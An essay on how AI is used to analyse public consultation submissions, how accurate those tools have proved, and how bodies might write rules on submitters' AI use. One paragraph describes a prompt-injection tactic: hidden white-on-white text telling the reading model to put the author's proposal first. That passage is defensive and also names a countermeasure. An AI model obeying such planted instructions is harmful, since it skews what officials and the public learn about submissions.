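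For each question, Consult proposed a list of themes based on all the answers, and four Scottish officials edited the lists over several rounds. A language model then assigned each answer to one or more themes. Six reviewers divided up the answers and corrected the model's assignments by ticking or unticking boxes.

The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a reviewer puts a letter under "safety" and "timetables", and the model puts it only under "safety". The model's precision (*P*), the share of its labels that are right, is 1. Its recall (*R*), the share of the right labels that it found, is 0.5. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which gives 0.67.

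Consult's average was 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60% of answers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other and chosen exactly the same labels 62% of the time. This suggests that Consult agreed with human reviewers nearly as much as they would have agreed with each other, although the comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different consultations. The Scottish reviewers also saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

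The corrections moved most themes by less than one place in the ranking on average, an effect that Makinson and colleagues, whose team built the tool, describe as negligible. But in the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes changed places. Consult had counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. The uncorrected figures would therefore have misled a minister about the most common concern.

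The more serious weakness was in recognising points that weren't on the list of themes. Consult used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Not all of the reviewers' uses marked arguments that Consult had missed, because they sometimes applied the label to general negativity or overlooked an existing theme. But in about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had apparently missed reasons that some people gave.

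Reviewers later found that Consult had identified most of the missing themes in a longer list, which it and the officials then cut to between 10 and 18 themes per question. Because the themes disappeared at that stage, keeping more of the longer list would probably fix the problem, while a better model might not.

Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer. The UK government said in a press release that officials would always review the themes and how the answers were sorted, but the reviewers hoped to check only some of the answers in future. At 23 seconds each, 100,000 answers would take one person about 17 weeks to check, so departments will be tempted to check only some too.

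### Councils

The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* describes how Xinyu Fu of the University of Waikato and three colleagues tested ChatGPT on feedback that Hamilton City Council in New Zealand received in 2022 about a change to its local plan. They asked it for each submitter's position, reasons and requested decision, and for the tone and planning topics. They gave it no worked examples and compared its answers with those of human planners.

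ChatGPT identified the tone correctly 94.1% of the time, the reasons 87.3%, the requested decision 85.8% and the position 81.7%. Tone is the least useful of these to planners, because someone can write an angry letter in favour of a plan. The test used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models would probably do better. Fu told RNZ that small changes in the wording of an instruction can change the answers, so a council should test and refine its instructions on a sample of submissions and then keep them fixed.

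In England, the University of Liverpool and the planning authority for the Cambridge area developed a tool called PlanAI and tested it on three live consultations, which planners processed in parallel. The University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) reports that a planning officer took 18 hours to summarise 320 submissions and PlanAI took 16 minutes, with no discernible difference in quality.

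The officer spent just over 60 hours on the whole job, including downloading and processing the submissions. Replacing 18 of those hours with 16 minutes saves about 30% of the total, which is useful but much less dramatic. The university also helped build the tool it was assessing.

Five more English authorities have since tried PlanAI. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the ministry responsible for planning, says they reported time savings of around 90%, again on one part of the process. Removing personal details, formatting the data and repeating the analysis took some of them two to three weeks. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some early reports also did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those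 raised by few.

The Cambridge authority let people opt out of AI summaries. About 5% did, and staff analysed their responses by hand. Offering this choice is a low-effort way to reassure people, although it makes the two sets of responses slightly harder to compare.

Nelson City Council in New Zealand was more cautious with the 1,505 submissions on its long-term plan. It told people on the submission form that it was trying out AI, removed personal data first, and used the results for a first draft of its report. Staff and elected members still read every submission. The council therefore saved time on writing but not on reading, so its approach would not work for 300,000 submissions.

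### US agencies

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Work on the tool began in July 2023 with comments on a foreign quarantine rule, according to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an inventory entry from the CDC's parent department, HHS. Staff could have trained a simpler program on comments they had labelled by hand, but they would have had to repeat the labelling for rules on other subjects, which a general model does not require.

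The same entry lists documentation of the model's training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable, so outsiders can't tell how often the tool is wrong. An error about someone's position matters less in rulemaking than it would in a vote, because agencies are not permitted to decide by counting supporters.

Another CDC tool groups comments by topic, and staff then read all of them. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* describes manual review as a legal requirement. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, a different HHS agency used a model to tag comments by topic, tone and intent (such as a question or suggestion) and to draft summaries, but has since retired it.

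The Department of Transportation's strategy for 2026 and 2027, *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, includes a department-wide "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" that would categorise comments and combine them for officials to review. Lee reports that the department is using agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their tone.

### What agency staff think

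*AI and Public Comment*, by Brian Erickson, reports on 26 interviews about environmental rulemaking with staff at federal agencies and at state agencies in Oregon and Washington. The staff hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them give more thought to public comments.

They worried about personal data, the technology's environmental impact, and losing their own skills or jobs. They also had many worries about accuracy, fearing that a model would lose context or give a different answer the next day, and that checking its output would use up the time saved. Some also expected managers to respond to faster analysis by giving them more work, leaving no time to improve the analysis.

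One interviewee used a chatbot as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find where to look in the letters, and then read those passages directly. Another did not want to give up human contact with people's concerns just to save time, and thought colleagues with doctorates in data analysis would find the suggestion insulting. The interviews can't show how common either view is. The first person's method avoids many of the problems with summaries, because an official who is directed to the wrong page will notice the error, while someone who reads only a summary won't notice what it left out.

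### Must an official read the comments?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant material people submit, but doesn't specify who must read it or how. Aida argues that the procedure nonetheless assumes human thought. In her example, a housing department has AI draft a proposed rule, analyse the comments and write the replies, and an official reviews each draft. The public might receive unusually detailed answers even though nobody at the department has read the best comments in full.

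She also worries about leading instructions. An employee ordered to rebut every critical comment may start to have doubts while writing, but a model given the same order is much less likely to object.

*Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, an earlier post by Jones and Ünel on the same law blog, points out that nothing in the Act prohibits such tools. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. Jones and Ünel expect courts to look at the final rule. If the agency bases the rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains its reasons coherently, judges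 will probably not ask how it used AI. They accept that a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons might count heavy use of AI against it.

Other critics argue that nobody can trace how a model reaches its conclusions, so an agency can't show a court that it reasoned properly. This is a good objection to letting a model choose the limit on a sterilising gas, but a weaker one to using it to sort comments, because anyone can compare a comment with its label, and the thought processes of a contractor doing the same work are hidden too.

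Omissions are harder to detect. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that agencies avoid using a model when checking its work would take as much effort as doing it themselves. He isn't sure that summarising thousands of comments passes this test, since the obvious way to find a missing point is to read everything. He suggests running the model on comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summary of new comments against a sample of comments that staff consider significant.

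Such a test would need to be fairly large. If staff picked 20 important points and the model found them all, it could still plausibly miss up to about 14% of such points. With 100 points and no misses, that figure falls to about 3%.

The comparison with contractors is persuasive for routine sorting but has limits. One model may make the same mistake in 20,000 comments, while ten contractors will make different mistakes. A model also makes it easier to exclude people quietly. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender, Government Executive reported. He had in mind a 2025 case in which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants connected with diversity programmes, which officials wanted to cancel. Contractors could receive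 a similar order about comments, but more people would know about it and one of them might refuse.

Aida, Jones and Ünel all want agencies to disclose their use of AI. Aida suggests that this might include the models and prompts (the instructions given to the model), and Jones and Ünel would also let the public comment on the choice of model. Publishing the prompts would reveal any instruction to ignore certain comments. In April 2026 the Administrative Conference sought consultants for a project on processing comments that is meant to lead to a formal recommendation, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). It asked the public for views in October.

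### When a model reads what a model wrote

AI drafting makes some of these errors more likely. Suppose the bus union's 6,000 letters are all worded differently, so software for removing duplicates keeps every one. A tool that builds its themes from the whole collection may then split the nurses' complaint into several themes, such as late shifts, safety at night and staff shortages. When officials cut the list of themes to 15, they could easily drop the broken ramp. They could reduce the risk by building the list from a few of the union's letters and all the other submissions.

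Fluent writing may also get more attention than it deserves. A chatbot can organise a submission into numbered recommendations that another model can easily extract, but a carer dictating a message may mention her best idea halfway through a story about her mother. None of the evaluations above measured whether models treat such writers worse. A council could test this by having a model polish 50 rough submissions without changing their content, then comparing how many proposals its reading tool finds in each version.

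Some submitters may try to influence the AI model that reads their submissions. A document can contain an instruction to put the author's proposal first, written in white text on a white background so that a person looking at the page would not see it. Staff can defend against this by giving the model only the text visible on the page, but a visible instruction would still reach the model unless someone noticed it.

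False claims can become more convincing when they are summarised. Alan's letter cites an invented 2019 study, and a model asked for the main evidence might write that "research links bus cuts to missed appointments". Comparing this summary with the letter would reveal no error. But it leaves out Alan's name and the reference, so a committee member cannot tell that the "research" is one unchecked footnote. The summary should attribute the claim to a 2019 study cited by one submitter, give the submission number, and note whether anyone has found the study.

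## Writing a disclosure rule

A receiving body can ask submitters how they used AI, rather than trying to work it out from the text. Whoever writes the disclosure rule has to decide which uses submitters must disclose, what they must say about them, whether to publish the answers, who is responsible for mistakes, and what happens to anyone who ignores the rule.

### Three sets of instructions

The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* covers planning appeals, applications and examinations in England and Wales. People may use AI, but they must declare it if they intentionally used it to create or substantially change part of what they send.

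South Oxfordshire District Council, in England, goes further in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in submissions*. It asks people to declare any use of AI in complaints, applications, letters and comments on planning matters, and offers a short declaration to copy.

*Using AI for Submissions to the Royal Commission*, a fact sheet for Australia's antisemitism royal commission, includes no request to declare AI use. National Legal Aid published it in June 2026 as advice to people making submissions, so it isn't a rule of the commission.

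| | Planning Inspectorate | South Oxfordshire District Council | Royal commission fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to declare | Drafting, substantial rewriting, translation, summaries, analysis, making or altering images and videos | Any use, in any part of the document | None |
| Exempt tools | Spelling, grammar, formatting and accessibility tools | None listed | All |
| What to state | What AI did, in which parts, and what checks the person made | That the person used AI and reviewed the text | Nothing |
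| Who vouches for it | The submitter, and each expert separately | The submitter | The submitter should proofread it |
| What may follow | Questions from the inspector; an award of costs for improper use | Questions or a request for evidence | Nothing stated |

### Which uses to declare

South Oxfordshire's rule is simple but hard to follow, because word processors and phones now correct grammar with AI, often without notifying the user. The council lists better spelling and grammar among the benefits of AI, so even a corrected comma seems to require a declaration. If 90% of respondents have to declare something, the declarations won't help staff decide whose submission to check.

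The Inspectorate exempts routine tools because people often can't tell when those tools have operated. But it's unclear where a grammar suggestion ends and a substantial rewrite begins. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a clumsy paragraph may get back a new one. AI detectors couldn't settle the question, because they often flag light edits too.

The line between access and drafting is just as unclear. A dictation program is clearly exempt as an accessibility tool. A dyslexic resident who asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter is using it for both access and drafting, and the guidance doesn't specify which use determines whether she must declare it. Residents who use AI to translate must declare it.

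The Inspectorate's list of uses that trigger a declaration leaves out research, the use that matters most for accuracy, although an agent's sample declaration mentions using AI to research a site's history. Suppose Alan, the retired driver in the imaginary bus inquiry, asked a chatbot for a study and typed the rest of his letter himself. He could reasonably conclude that he had nothing to declare, but a migrant who wrote every fact herself and had a chatbot translate them would have to declare it. If a disclosure rule includes only one question, it should be whether AI supplied any facts, quotations or references.

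### What a declaration should contain

Staff learn very little from a bare statement that someone used AI. The Inspectorate asks people to explain what they used AI for and, if it affected only part of a document, to identify that part. In its sample disclosure for a member of the public, a resident reports using AI to summarise and understand a transport assessment. An inspector who reads this knows that the resident's objections may rest on the summary, and can compare them with the assessment itself.

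The Inspectorate also asks what checks people made. This is the most useful item on its list, but the answer in the resident's sample is "I have checked my response", which could mean reading it through once. The answer in the agent's sample is better because anyone can test its claim that every quotation is a genuine, unedited extract from the original.

Each expert who intentionally used AI must make a separate declaration, because the Inspectorate thinks a single declaration for a whole case is unlikely to give enough information. Separate declarations could have helped in 2023, when five academics put their names to submissions containing false claims that one of them had got from Google Bard. Asking all five what they had checked would have given the other four a reason to ask where the claims came from.

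Public authorities have to follow the Inspectorate's rule too. A local planning authority must declare its own AI use, and it can't send an AI summary of residents' letters in place of the letters, since the summary might omit something the inspector needs to consider. Skerry (2026) similarly argues in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that US agencies should disclose which AI they use in rulemaking, and when and how they use it. A rule that required submitters to declare their AI use but exempted the secretariat would be hard to defend.

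Neither English body says whether it will publish the declarations. The Inspectorate lets people put theirs in a covering email or in the document itself, which may affect who sees it. Publication would help rivals and journalists choose which references to check, but it would also help opponents dismiss a letter without answering it. It could also expose private information. Someone who explained that they used AI because of dyslexia would reveal the condition to anyone who searched for their name. Staff could publish only the totals.

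### What happens to people who break the rule

In English and Welsh planning appeals, someone whose unreasonable behaviour wastes another party's money may have to repay it. The Planning Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour and lead to an award of costs.

The warning concerns improper use of AI, not failure to declare it, so a developer who quietly used AI to draft an accurate statement has little to fear. If a developer cites an invented heritage report and the council hires a consultant to respond, the developer may have to pay the consultant's bill. Tying the penalty to the harm is sensible, but a resident who has never dealt with an appeal may read "award of costs" and decide not to write. The Inspectorate could prevent this by explaining when residents might have to pay.

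South Oxfordshire District Council has no penalty for undisclosed AI use. It may ask for clarification or evidence if something looks wrong, and it promises to base its decisions on the evidence, regardless of whether someone used AI. That promise probably encourages honesty more than a threat would, because it gives people less reason to hide their use of AI.

Parliamentary committees have fewer options than courts because they cannot make a losing party pay costs. The Australian parliament has also, in practice, treated false evidence as contempt only when the witness meant to deceive. Requiring people to declare that they opened every source could still make deceit easier to prove. An academic may sincerely believe a false claim about KPMG, but he would know whether he had opened his sources. Parliamentary privilege would keep the declaration out of court, but parliament could still use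 it in its own proceedings.

Milder consequences may be more useful. A committee could decline to invite the person to speak, as New Zealand committees tend to do, or refuse to rely on a claim until its author provides the source.

### What parliaments ask for

New Zealand's parliament has no rule against AI drafting. In Wales, the tips in the Senedd's *Guide to written evidence* (2024) don't mention AI. The Senedd asks people to support their views with evidence, link to relevant material, be honest, and preferably stay under 3,000 words.

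These requests are old-fashioned, but they help with several problems that AI causes. A link makes a reference quicker to check. A word limit helps with long, padded submissions, which a declaration wouldn't shorten. The Planning Inspectorate warns that too much AI can keep an inspector from understanding someone's main points, and disclosing its use doesn't prevent that.

The Australian Senate's climate committee considered the use of AI in submissions in March 2026, after receiving some with false references. In paragraph 9.32 of its report, in the chapter *Committee view*, it noted that people were using AI to write submissions to agencies and parliamentary inquiries, "including this one". It suggested "there could be value in developing a framework to guide submitters" on using and disclosing AI.

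For consultations on energy projects, the committee thought this could include "thresholds for consideration of submissions based on location where appropriate", and gave the example of community-based and outside views. It also mentioned "penalties for fraudulent work" to deter large numbers of fraudulent submissions to parliamentary committees and consultations.

None of this is among the report's 21 numbered recommendations. Government responses to committee reports normally go through the numbered recommendations, so ministers can easily pass over a suggestion made elsewhere. The committee also worded its suggestion tentatively and left the content of the framework to someone else.

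A location threshold has some merit. If a council wants to know whether neighbours will accept a wind farm, 5,000 letters from another state don't help. But a bird scientist 1,000 kilometres away may have the only good data on the eagles that nest at the site, and a threshold for considering submissions would exclude her data along with the letters. The consultation could avoid this by reporting local and outside opinions separately and considering evidence from anywhere.

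The proposal for penalties depends on what "fraudulent" means. Filing a letter under a stranger's name is fraudulent in the ordinary sense, but Alan's citing an invented study is not, because he believed the study was real. A penalty that covered both would frighten people like Alan and do little more to deter professional impersonators. Parliamentary privilege would also be an obstacle to penalties for submissions to a Senate committee, though not for submissions to consultations run by an energy company or a planning department.

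### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The US House of Representatives has worked on two versions of a bill, H.R. 7528 in 2024 and H.R. 9643 in 2026. Both would put duties on agencies instead of commenters, so nobody would have to declare how they wrote a comment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) defines a comment as computer-generated if software, not a person, primarily generated its "substance". It defines a mass comment as one of a large, organised batch of "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people or organisations. Agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human submitted each electronic comment, and would have to label mass comments where they could reasonably identify them.

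Each agency would have a year to set a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments, and then up to 60 days to publish it where practicable. The comments would not be labeled. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and GAO would have two years to recommend ways of identifying computer-generated comments. Agencies could therefore have to write their policies a year before GAO advised them on how to identify the comments covered.

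The human check is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. It concerns who submitted a comment, not who wrote it or whether the name is real. Representative Clay Higgins, the bill's sponsor, complained of repeated comments from false profiles, apparently including one person who used many email addresses, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Because that person is human, they could pass the check each time, as could the paid workers who solve CAPTCHAs.

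Committee staff described the bill in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026) as requiring agencies to verify that a human submitted each comment. The bill's text requires agencies to verify *whether* a human did, and doesn't tell them to reject a comment that fails. Agencies could therefore still consider a useful comment submitted by software, but each agency's policy would determine what happens when a comment fails the check.

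The first bill had support from both parties. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Roll Call* (2024), the committee approved it by 31 votes to 9 in March 2024. All nine opponents were Democrats, but ten Democrats voted in favour. The full House passed it on 6 May.

In the debate that day, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the committee, supported a clause that would have let agencies post one representative copy of a mass comment, provided they showed how many copies they received so that readers could still see the volume of public feeling. Raskin added that the sponsors had revised the bill to address concerns from the administration and outside groups.

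A Senate committee's later version, U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), dropped the verification, labels and agency policies and kept only reports to Congress. It also added falsely attributed comments, which the House had left out, to what the budget office had to report on. The committee approved this version 9 to 0, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Record* (2024). The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 17 December 2024, as FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) shows, and lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

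Higgins reintroduced the House's original text in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Clay Higgins argued that floods of computer-generated comments dilute the views of legitimate individuals and give a false sense of public opinion. The House committee approved the new bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Legis1 reported that the vote split strictly along party lines, with Republicans in favour. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action.

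The vote count doesn't explain why Democratic support disappeared. Higgins said the bill's authors had changed it to meet Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The main change is that the chairman's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), no longer lets agencies post a single copy.

That clause would have kept dockets short, but it also covered letters that changed a standard text. If one passenger had added the broken ramp to a template, an agency could have posted someone else's copy instead. The public file would then have left out the ramp, though officials would still have had to consider it. Without the clause, the docket may be longer, but outsiders can check whether the agency missed anything.

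Skerry's memo predates the new bill by two months and doesn't discuss it, but it shows which parts a consumer group might support or oppose. Public Citizen opposes any rule that stops individuals from using AI to write or edit comments. It wants technology that separates real comments from fake ones, and has "grave concerns" about bots that submit comments expressing views nobody holds. A human check would help with simple bots, but not with false names. The group also supports mass campaigns that don't use AI, and advises advocates to avoid companies that generate comments with AI until more is known about them.

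### Three difficult submitters

These rules would show different weaknesses when applied to an honest but careless academic, a group that denies AI wrote its text, and a campaign platform with real supporters. The table shows the likely results.

| Rule | Careless academic | Group that denies AI wrote its text | Platform with real supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare any AI use | Declares it, but the errors remain | Must declare the editing | Supporters may not know that AI was involved |
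| Declare substantial use and checks | Must check, or admit to not checking | May call it editing and stay silent | Unclear whether the supporter or organiser declares |
| Proofread; no declaration | May miss errors that sound plausible | No need to discuss AI | Supporters check their own details |
| Verify that a human submitted it | Passes | Passes | May fail if software sends the letters |
| Open and check every cited source | Fails unless the sources support the claims | Fails if references are false, whoever wrote them | Organiser must check the claims it supplies |

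The case of Guthrie, the academic who used Bard in 2023, shows the limits of disclosure most clearly. The original submissions cited Bard as a source, so the committee already had the information a disclosure rule would have provided, and it published them anyway. A declaration can help only if someone acts on it, for example by checking the case studies or sending them to KPMG and Deloitte.

Rainforest Reserves Australia said that a person had written its submission and AI had edited it. South Oxfordshire's rule would have required the group to declare this. The Inspectorate's rule might not have, because the group could have argued that the editing fell short of a substantial rewrite. If a senator was right that seven of the submission's 15 references were false, the group would have broken a duty to check sources, however it had produced the text.

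Disclosure rules may not work well for letters produced through a platform, such as those from the bus union's 6,000 passengers. South Oxfordshire's declaration begins with the sender confirming that they used AI, but a passenger who used a website may not know whether AI wrote her letter. Under the US bill, the letters might count as neither computer-generated nor mass comments, because the passengers supply much of the substance and no two letters are identical.

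The organiser is the right person to ask. The union could file one declaration giving its name, the questions it asked, the claims it added and how it recorded each passenger's approval. In the South Coast case, a similar rule would have required the organiser to declare who paid for the 20,000 emails and whether AI had worded them. Skerry describes those emails as AI-generated, which the company that sent them denies. An organiser could lie, but investigators could check its specific statements against invoices and logs.

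### Disclosure compared with a duty to check sources

A duty to check sources would require submitters to open each work they cite and confirm it supports their claim. The duty wouldn't require a definition of AI use, and staff could enforce it without an AI detector.

Disclosure depends on honesty, and the people least likely to disclose may be the ones whose work most needs checking. Suppose an inquiry receives 1,000 submissions, 400 of which involved AI, and that 40 of those 400 and none of the other 600 contain an invented reference. If AI use is declared in 60% of the 360 AI-assisted submissions without invented references but only 30% of the 40 with them, staff who check every declared submission will check 228 and catch 12 of the 40. Checking 228 of the 1,000 submissions at random would catch about nine.

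In this example, a disclosure rule adds about three catches for all the forms that people fill in. It would do much better if careless users declared as often as careful ones, since staff would then find 24 by checking 240. But if fewer than about 23% of the careless users declared, staff would do better to ignore the declarations and choose submissions at random. The percentages are invented, but a committee could get real ones by checking a random sample of declared and undeclared submissions.

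A duty to check sources also depends on people obeying it. Someone in a hurry can tick "I opened every source" as easily as a box about AI. The difference is that staff can look up the sources. They can also ask submitters for a link and page number, or for the sentence that supports each claim. These are harder to supply for a work that doesn't exist, but a chatbot could invent them too, so staff would still need to check a sample.

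The work would fall mostly on people who cite a lot. At 15 minutes a reference, a submission with ten references would take two and a half hours to check. That is a fair demand on a campaign group or a professor, and it saves the secretariat from checking everyone's references itself. A farmer who describes turbine noise at night would have no references to check. Someone who can't get past a journal's paywall should be able to cite a news report or summary instead, as long as they make clear that's what they read.

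Disclosure is still necessary where the use of AI affects how much weight the evidence deserves. The Planning Inspectorate asks about generated or altered images and videos, and cautions against exaggerated illustrations of a proposal. A committee can't check a photograph of dead birds under a turbine by looking up a reference, so it needs to know if the photograph was generated by AI. It also needs to know if AI wrote a summary of interviews submitted in place of the transcripts, or if the experiences in a personal account came from a model.

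### Stigma and the burden on disabled people and migrants

People may also hide their use of AI because they expect a declaration to count against them. Staff might not intend this, but a committee member with 243 submissions to read could easily skim the ones marked "AI-assisted". South Oxfordshire's promise to decide on the evidence helps, and staff could reinforce it by withholding declarations from committee members until the members need them.

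A general AI declaration would most burden people who use AI as an accessibility aid. A man who has had a stroke and uses a chatbot to put his sentences in order would have to explain himself, when a fluent writer may have nothing to declare. South Oxfordshire recognises that AI can support people who need help with writing, but its rule still applies to them. An exemption for accessibility would help only if people didn't have to prove a disability to use it. The simplest solution is to exempt drafting and language help for everyone.

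South Oxfordshire's declaration has senders confirm that they reviewed the submission and that it reflects their own views. A woman who writes in Vietnamese and can't read English can't honestly confirm this about an English translation. She could send both texts, so that the council had her own words if a sentence in the translation looked odd. The Inspectorate already requires authorities to supply the original documents behind an AI summary, and inviting the originals of translated submissions would be reasonable too.

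Privacy fears may deter some of the same people. National Legal Aid warns people approaching the antisemitism commission that AI tools may store what they type and use it for training. That risk matters to someone describing an attack on their family. A receiving body can protect that person better by offering help from staff or a private drafting tool than by asking which chatbot they used.

### A possible rule

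A parliamentary committee could put most of this into five sentences on its submissions page:

- You may use AI to write, edit or translate your submission, and you don't have to tell the committee.
- If you cite a source, open it, check that it supports what you say, and give a link or page number.
- If you accuse a named person or organisation of wrongdoing, explain how you know.
- Tell the committee if AI made or changed an image or recording, or if you are sending an AI summary in place of original documents.
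- If you are organising a campaign, tell the committee who you are, who is paying, what wording or software you gave people, and how they agreed to send it.

The committee would then need to tell people what happens if staff can't find a source. Staff could give the submitter a week to supply it. If the submitter didn't, the committee could leave out the claim or publish it with a note, and check the person's other references.

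Alan would probably discover his mistake when he tried to find a link to the 2019 study. He could delete the reference and still tell the inquiry about the passengers who had missed their appointments. The lobbyist who filed a letter in Maria Costa's name would ignore all five sentences, so the committee would still have to contact Costa to find out that she hadn't sent it.
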